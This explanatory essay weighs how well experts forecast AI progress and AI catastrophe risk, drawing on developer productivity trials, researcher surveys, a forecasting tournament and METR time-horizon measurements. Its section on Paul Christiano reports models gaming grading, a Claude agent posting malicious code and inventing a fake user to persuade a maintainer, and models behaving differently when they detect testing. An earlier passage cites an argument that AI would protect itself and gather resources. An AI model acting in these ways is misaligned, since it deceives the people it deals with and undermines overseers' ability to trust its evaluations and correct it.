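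People can also misjudge how much AI speeds up their own work. Sarma and colleagues describe a randomized trial in which experienced programmers took 19% longer with AI tools but believed the tools had made them 20% faster. The trial doesn't show how much AI helps today, because its tools dated from early 2025 and are now badly out of date. But it is a good example of fractionated expertise, because the programmers were skilled at their work yet couldn't tell whether a tool was helping them.

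### Risk gives even less feedback

Intuitive estimates of the probability of an AI catastrophe deserve less trust than intuitive timelines, because people who forecast AI progress can at least check their predictions about next year's models. Suppose one researcher puts the chance that AI will cause human extinction at 10% and another at 0.1%. If humanity survives, that will barely show which estimate was better, since both researchers gave survival a probability of at least 90%. If humanity does not survive, nobody will be left to learn from the result. Smaller accidents show how AI systems misbehave, but they are weak evidence about whether people could stop a much more capable system.

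This applies equally to researchers who feel sure the danger is negligible, because they have had no more feedback on catastrophes than the worried ones. In the survey by Grace and colleagues, the share of respondents who gave at least a 10% chance to outcomes as bad as human extinction also varied with the wording of the question, from 38% to 51%.

Armstrong thinks expert opinion about timelines is nearly worthless, but some claims about risk are much more solid because they depend on arguments rather than expertise. He compares AI with the iPhone. Forecasters failed to predict when such a phone would appear, but the ordinary economics of copying and competition still applied to it.

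One example he has in mind is Stephen Omohundro's 2008 argument that AI systems with very different goals would tend to protect themselves and acquire resources, because both help with almost any goal. A reader can look for a flaw in that reasoning without knowing whether Omohundro has good intuitions.

Armstrong and Sotala acknowledge that arguments do not remove the need for judgment. Unless everyone agrees that a philosophical argument is correct, people who rely on it are partly relying on its author. Their example is the philosopher John Lucas, who argued in 1961 that AI was impossible because a formal system could not recognize the truth of a certain statement about itself. They point out that Lucas tacitly assumed a real computer program would behave like an idealized logical system, and that nobody has shown that humans could pass the equivalent test. A critic could find these gaps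 without any skill at forecasting, but would have had nothing to examine if Lucas had only reported a feeling that AI was impossible.

### Paul Christiano's three-year warning

A recent warning shows how to separate an argument from the probability attached to it. Paul Christiano led research at OpenAI on making AI systems do what people intend, and helped invent the technique of training AI on people's ratings of its answers. *Driverless* (Wells, 2026) reports that he opened a lecture series in Toronto in November 2026 by warning of "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next 3 years." He meant a situation in which AI systems pursuing goals are in charge and people cannot stop them. He put the chance at "something like a coin flip" if development continues as fast as possible.

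Christiano's experience is a good reason to listen to his argument but a much weaker reason to adopt his estimate, because nobody has had practice predicting AI takeovers.

The argument starts from claims that other people can check. One, which Field (2026) summarizes in *'Sock puppets'*, is that training rewards models for high scores, which is different from helping people, and that models are learning to game the grading. Researchers can test this by comparing a model's score with what it did. Christiano's example was a Claude agent that posted malicious code online during a safety evaluation, then invented a second user to persuade the software's maintainer that its request was reasonable. This case shows that such behavior is possible, but not how common it is.

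Christiano also said that AI systems can become aware that they are being tested and already adjust their behavior to suit the evaluator (reported by Gibbs, 2026, in *Expert warns AI could create confusion to undermine governments*). Researchers can check this claim too, and if it is true, good behavior in a test is less reassuring.

Later steps are harder to check. In *Paul Christiano* (Patel, 2026), an interview, Christiano gave about a one-in-three chance of superintelligence within a year if development does not slow down. He thought people would quite likely lose control at some point during such rapid progress. He also doubted that AI companies could safely delay, because their security is too weak to stop others from stealing the systems. Outside experts can inspect a company's security today. But the date of superintelligence is a timeline, with all the problems of timelines. Whether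 governments will step in is a political forecast, and AI research is little preparation for making one.

The final probability depends on all of these judgments. Christiano put the risk of takeover within a year at significantly more than 10% if developers go full speed ahead. He thinks superintelligence has a one-in-three chance of arriving in that time, so if a takeover requires it, the chance of takeover once it exists must be well over 30%. Someone could accept all of his reasoning about how control might be lost, halve both probabilities, and end up with a quarter of the risk. There have been no past takeovers to show whose estimate is closer. But a quarter of 10% is still 2.5% in a single year, which would be very high for a disaster of this size, so a person who distrusts Christiano's number may still have reason to act on his argument.

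## How AI experts' predictions have turned out

Nobody can yet score AI researchers' forecasts of human-level AI. The researchers' record is mixed on smaller questions, such as which of two ideas will work better or how high AI will score on a test, even when those questions are close to their own work.

### Picking the better research idea

Researchers constantly have to guess which ideas deserve an experiment, so skilled intuition should be easiest to find in these guesses. In *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, Wen, Si and colleagues (2025) tested this intuition with pairs of ideas from the same published paper, such as two methods for getting a chatbot to ignore its safety rules. Experts read a summary of each idea, without the results, and predicted which had done better on most of the paper's benchmarks (standard tests).

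The experts were 25 researchers who work on AI and language. About two-thirds had published on their assigned topic. Five of them judged each of 45 pairs, spending about nine minutes on a pair. Their majority vote was right 48.9% of the time, slightly below the 50% expected from guessing. Wen and colleagues also picked out the best researcher on each topic after seeing the scores, and even these researchers were right only 60% of the time.

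With 45 pairs, luck could easily move the score by 15 points in either direction, so the test may have missed modest skill. But the experts don't seem to have shared a strong intuition of any kind. On average, a researcher agreed with the group's majority 75% of the time, compared with 69% for five people flipping coins.

On Kahneman and Klein's theory, either the summaries contained no cues to the results or the experts had never had the practice needed to recognize them. A language model's results are evidence for the second explanation. Wen and colleagues took GPT-4.1, which had done no better than chance, trained it on 6,000 older pairs with their results, and let it search earlier papers. It then got 64.4% of the same 45 pairs right, and 77% of a full set of 1,585. It also scored 63.6% on a set of unpublished projects, whose results it could not have seen.

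The summaries therefore contained useful cues, but years in the field had not taught these experts to pick the winning idea from a description. Researchers get feedback on their own experiments, but they are not shown thousands of other people's ideas along with the results. They may do better in ordinary work, where they can try a small version of an idea first.

### Knowing the job but not the tool

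*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reports the trial in which programmers were slower with AI but believed it had sped them up. The trial is close to a direct test of fractionated expertise because it scored the same people on two judgments about the same work.

Sixteen developers listed 246 tasks from software projects they had worked on for an average of five years. They forecast how long each task would take with and without AI tools, and researchers then randomly decided whether they could use the tools on it. The developers were fairly good at telling long tasks from short ones. The correlation between forecast and actual times was 0.59 without AI and 0.64 with it, where 1 would be perfect. But they expected AI to reduce the time they needed by 24%, and it increased that time by 19%.

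Their past feedback probably explains the difference. They had seen how long hundreds of tasks took, but they had never done the same task both with and without AI, just as the managers never find out how the candidates they rejected would have done.

AI experts were further off than the developers. Becker and colleagues gave 54 machine learning experts, some from leading AI companies, a detailed description of the study and offered them money for accurate predictions. On average, they predicted that AI would cut the developers' completion time by 38%. Economists, who presumably knew much less about the tools, predicted 39%. The measured slowdown was uncertain, with a confidence interval from 2% to 39%, but even the low end contradicts both groups' predictions.

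The experts may have been wrong partly because their predictions were too early. In August 2025, METR began a second trial with newer tools, ten of the original developers and 47 new ones (METR, 2026). The returning developers took 18% less time with AI and the new ones 4% less, though neither result rules out zero effect. METR thinks these figures probably understate the benefit. Some developers refused to take part because they did not want to work without AI, and 30% to 50% of participants held back tasks for the same reason.

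### The 2016 survey, checked in 2023

Predicting the whole field's progress is a different task from predicting the result of one experiment. In 2016, machine learning researchers made forecasts about 32 narrow milestones, such as folding laundry or transcribing speech as well as a person, for an earlier round of the survey that Grace and colleagues ran in 2023. They estimated how many years it would take for each milestone to have a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of being feasible, meaning that a leading lab could achieve it within a year if it tried.

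The researchers had the overall pace of AI progress about right. An analyst who checked the answers in February 2023 judged that AI had reached ten of the milestones, while the researchers' median answers implied about nine. Their Brier score was 0.21, where lower is better and always answering 50% scores 0.25. Multiplying all their predicted waiting times by 1.5 would have worsened the score to 0.26, and dividing them by 1.5 would have worsened it to 0.29.

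It is less clear that the experts knew which milestones would come first. Giving every milestone the same 28% chance, which keeps their total of nine expected successes, would have scored about 0.22, almost as good as their real forecasts. They did have some sense of the order, because randomly swapping their forecasts among the milestones worsened the score to 0.31. The analyst also rounded many of their probabilities down, which probably made the forecasts somewhat less accurate.

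The score depends on disputed judgments too. It was 0.19 until critics persuaded the analyst to change two of them, including whether AI had beaten the best human players at the video game StarCraft. Counting AI as able to write a good high school essay, as some critics wanted, would have raised it to 0.24. On the other hand, the researchers lost points for expecting AI to win at Angry Birds, though labs may not have tried very hard to make it win.

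The 2022 survey raises a more serious objection. Researchers again put several milestones about five years away, but ChatGPT reached some of them within months, and AI had already reached at least one before the survey began. The critic who pointed this out suspected that the 2016 group had been lucky. The analyst replied that some forecasts had at least moved in the right direction. For example, the median forecast for AI that answers open-ended questions well had fallen from ten years away to about three.

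The 2016 group gave AI only a 10% chance of being able to win the Putnam, a mathematics contest for undergraduates, by 2031. That may be one of their worst forecasts, since AI systems performed at gold-medal level in the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students, in July 2025. The check also came too early to include this result.

### Experts against superforecasters

A poor forecast can still be the best available, so it helps to compare experts with other people. The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament of 2022 asked 169 superforecasters and specialists about AI, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* covers the 38 of the 172 questions whose answers are now known. Four of the results concerned AI, and the table shows the probability each group gave to what happened.

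| AI result | Domain experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition problems) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal level at the Mathematical Olympiad | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

The experts did better than the superforecasters on all four, but they still did poorly. If these were yes-or-no questions, the experts' average Brier score would be about 0.58 and the superforecasters' 0.82, both far worse than the 0.25 for always answering 50%.

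It is also hard to tell whether the experts understood AI better or were just more optimistic about it, since all four results were surprises in the same direction. Their forecasts about climate technology give some reason to suspect optimism. The experts' median forecast for the 2024 cost of hydrogen made with renewable electricity was $3.50 a kilogram and the superforecasters' was $4.50, but the actual cost was $7.50. The experts were also further off on how much carbon dioxide machines would remove from the air. They expected faster progress than the superforecasters did in both fields, but this made them more accurate only on AI.

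The two groups were equally accurate over all 38 questions. Both did much better than a sample of the educated public, so knowledge or practice at forecasting evidently helped. But individual forecasters, expert or not, did not beat two simple rules, which were to predict no change and to predict that the current trend would continue.

This resembles Meehl's result, and human inconsistency probably helps explain it here too. Taking the median of many forecasts cancels much of that inconsistency. It improved accuracy by about one standard deviation, but the medians still did not beat trend extrapolation.

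The questions also favored simple rules, because many concerned things that change slowly or unlikely events that did not happen. The comparison pools all the subjects, so it does not show that a trend line would have predicted the AI results. A rule that assumed no change would have missed them badly.

### Close on benchmarks, far off on revenue

Someone who can predict how well AI will score on tests may still not know what it will do in the world. The research group Epoch AI helped analyze a survey by the AI Digest in which 421 people forecast the state of AI at the end of 2025. About 73% said they had some professional or academic experience in AI, and 80% of those had five years or less, so the survey provides little evidence about senior researchers.

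| Question | At the time of forecast | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine learning research problems) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing real software) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (hacking contests) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (simple computer use) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
| Annualized revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |

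The median forecast was very close on two of the benchmarks and about 20 points too low on only one. The FrontierMath forecast is a little less impressive than it looks, because OpenAI's o3 model soon raised the score to 24% and people who answered late could take that into account. Even so, these were good forecasts in a year of rapid change.

The revenue forecast was only about half the true figure, partly because the survey gave an outdated starting point. The companies' annualized revenue was already about $6.4 billion at the end of 2024. But many forecasters seem to have expected revenue to double or triple in a year, and even tripling $6.4 billion gives only $19.2 billion, whereas revenue grew almost fivefold.

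Epoch AI suggests that forecasters had less good data on AI's effects in the world than on benchmarks. Forecasting revenue also depends on knowing what customers will pay for, and a person can follow AI research closely without learning much about that. The same forecasters expected 2% of Americans to name computers or advancing technology as the country's most important problem, but about 0.6% did.

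Forecasters who expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030 predicted benchmark scores about as accurately as those who expected this later, so their accuracy did not settle the argument about timelines. This is possible because two people can agree on next year's scores and disagree about how much the scores mean.

### Accuracy and beliefs about extinction

The 2022 tournament addressed the same kind of question about existential risks, such as human extinction. The Forecasting Research Institute found correlations close to zero between participants' short-range accuracy and their estimates of the risk, so their records gave little reason to favor higher or lower estimates.

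Forecasters' accuracy was not correlated with their estimates of extinction risk, so neither those with high estimates nor those with low ones can claim that the better forecasters agree with them. This does not show whether either set of estimates is wrong. If half of the most accurate forecasters and half of the least accurate think extinction is a serious danger, the correlation will be zero whether or not that belief is true.

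The test may also have been too weak to find a link. Thirty-eight questions measure skill only roughly, which pushes correlations toward zero. Many of the questions had little to do with how a catastrophe might unfold.

More questions from the tournament will have answers in 2030, including some on the share of people in work and on spending on computer research. One is whether Nick Bostrom, a philosopher known for writing about the dangers of AI, will affirm by then that artificial general intelligence exists. Experts gave this a 9% chance and superforecasters 1%. The answers will test forecasts made about eight years ahead, but many of the risk estimates look much further, to the end of the century.

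### A 2050 date and a forecast for December 2026

Most of these forecasters answered before AI's recent acceleration. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports newer forecasts, made in April and May 2026 by a panel of AI scientists, industry leaders, policy researchers and economists. The panel predicted when AI would outperform 90th-percentile professionals at nearly all the tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost.

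The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree this had happened before 2100. If it did happen, the experts' median date was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039. Superforecasters also gave 80%, with a median date of 2047. People often quote such dates without saying that they assume the event happens. Multiplying the experts' medians (80% × 50%) gives about a 40% chance by 2050.

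The panel also made a forecast that people can check much sooner, about the record 80% time horizon for AI systems. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that METR fits a curve showing how a system's chance of success falls as tasks get longer. The 80% time horizon is the task length at which the curve passes 80%. The record was 1.5 hours when the panel began answering on April 20, and the median expert expected it to reach 3.4 hours by the end of 2026.

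The experts' forecast of 3 hours and 24 minutes almost exactly matched the long-run trend of a doubling every seven months. But on May 8, before the panel had finished, METR published a figure of 3 hours and 6 minutes for Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, 18 minutes short of the forecast with nearly eight months to go. One more doubling would take the record past six hours.

METR has since added much longer tasks, and Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that some abilities are still growing exponentially. The experts' forecast was almost certainly too low. They also gave a 50% chance of an eight-hour horizon by 2030. That date looks too late, because even the old trend of doubling every seven months would go from the May figure to eight hours by about March 2027.

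Familiarity with the measure did little to prevent forecasting errors. Ajeya Cotra, who came third in the 2025 survey and now works at METR, forecast in January that the 50% time horizon would reach about 24 hours by the end of the year, which was somewhat above the trend. In February a new model reached about 12 hours. By March, Cotra's guess for the end of the year had risen to more than 100 hours (Cotra, 2026, *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*).

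The measurements are rough at this level. The 12-hour figure had a confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours, and METR warned in May that anything above 16 hours was unreliable with its tasks at the time. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, found that a systematic error in the human completion times could move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 either way, but the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. The growth rate is therefore better established than any particular number of hours.

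However, a steady doubling need not mean steady progress. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) reanalyzed results for 26 AI systems on 228 tasks and found that going from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier for AI than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases.

The experts could also have greatly underestimated progress on this measure and still be right about 2050, because it mostly covers tasks that a computer can mark automatically, and many professions depend on work that is harder to mark. According to Newsroom America, METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff judged none of the designs useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. METR rates the evaluation designs of newer models "borderline above the bar," up from "clearly below the bar" a year earlier. But Matt Putz of METR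 expects trends on such tasks to remain hard to establish, so forecasters can't reliably extrapolate progress in the abilities that matter most to the 2050 date.
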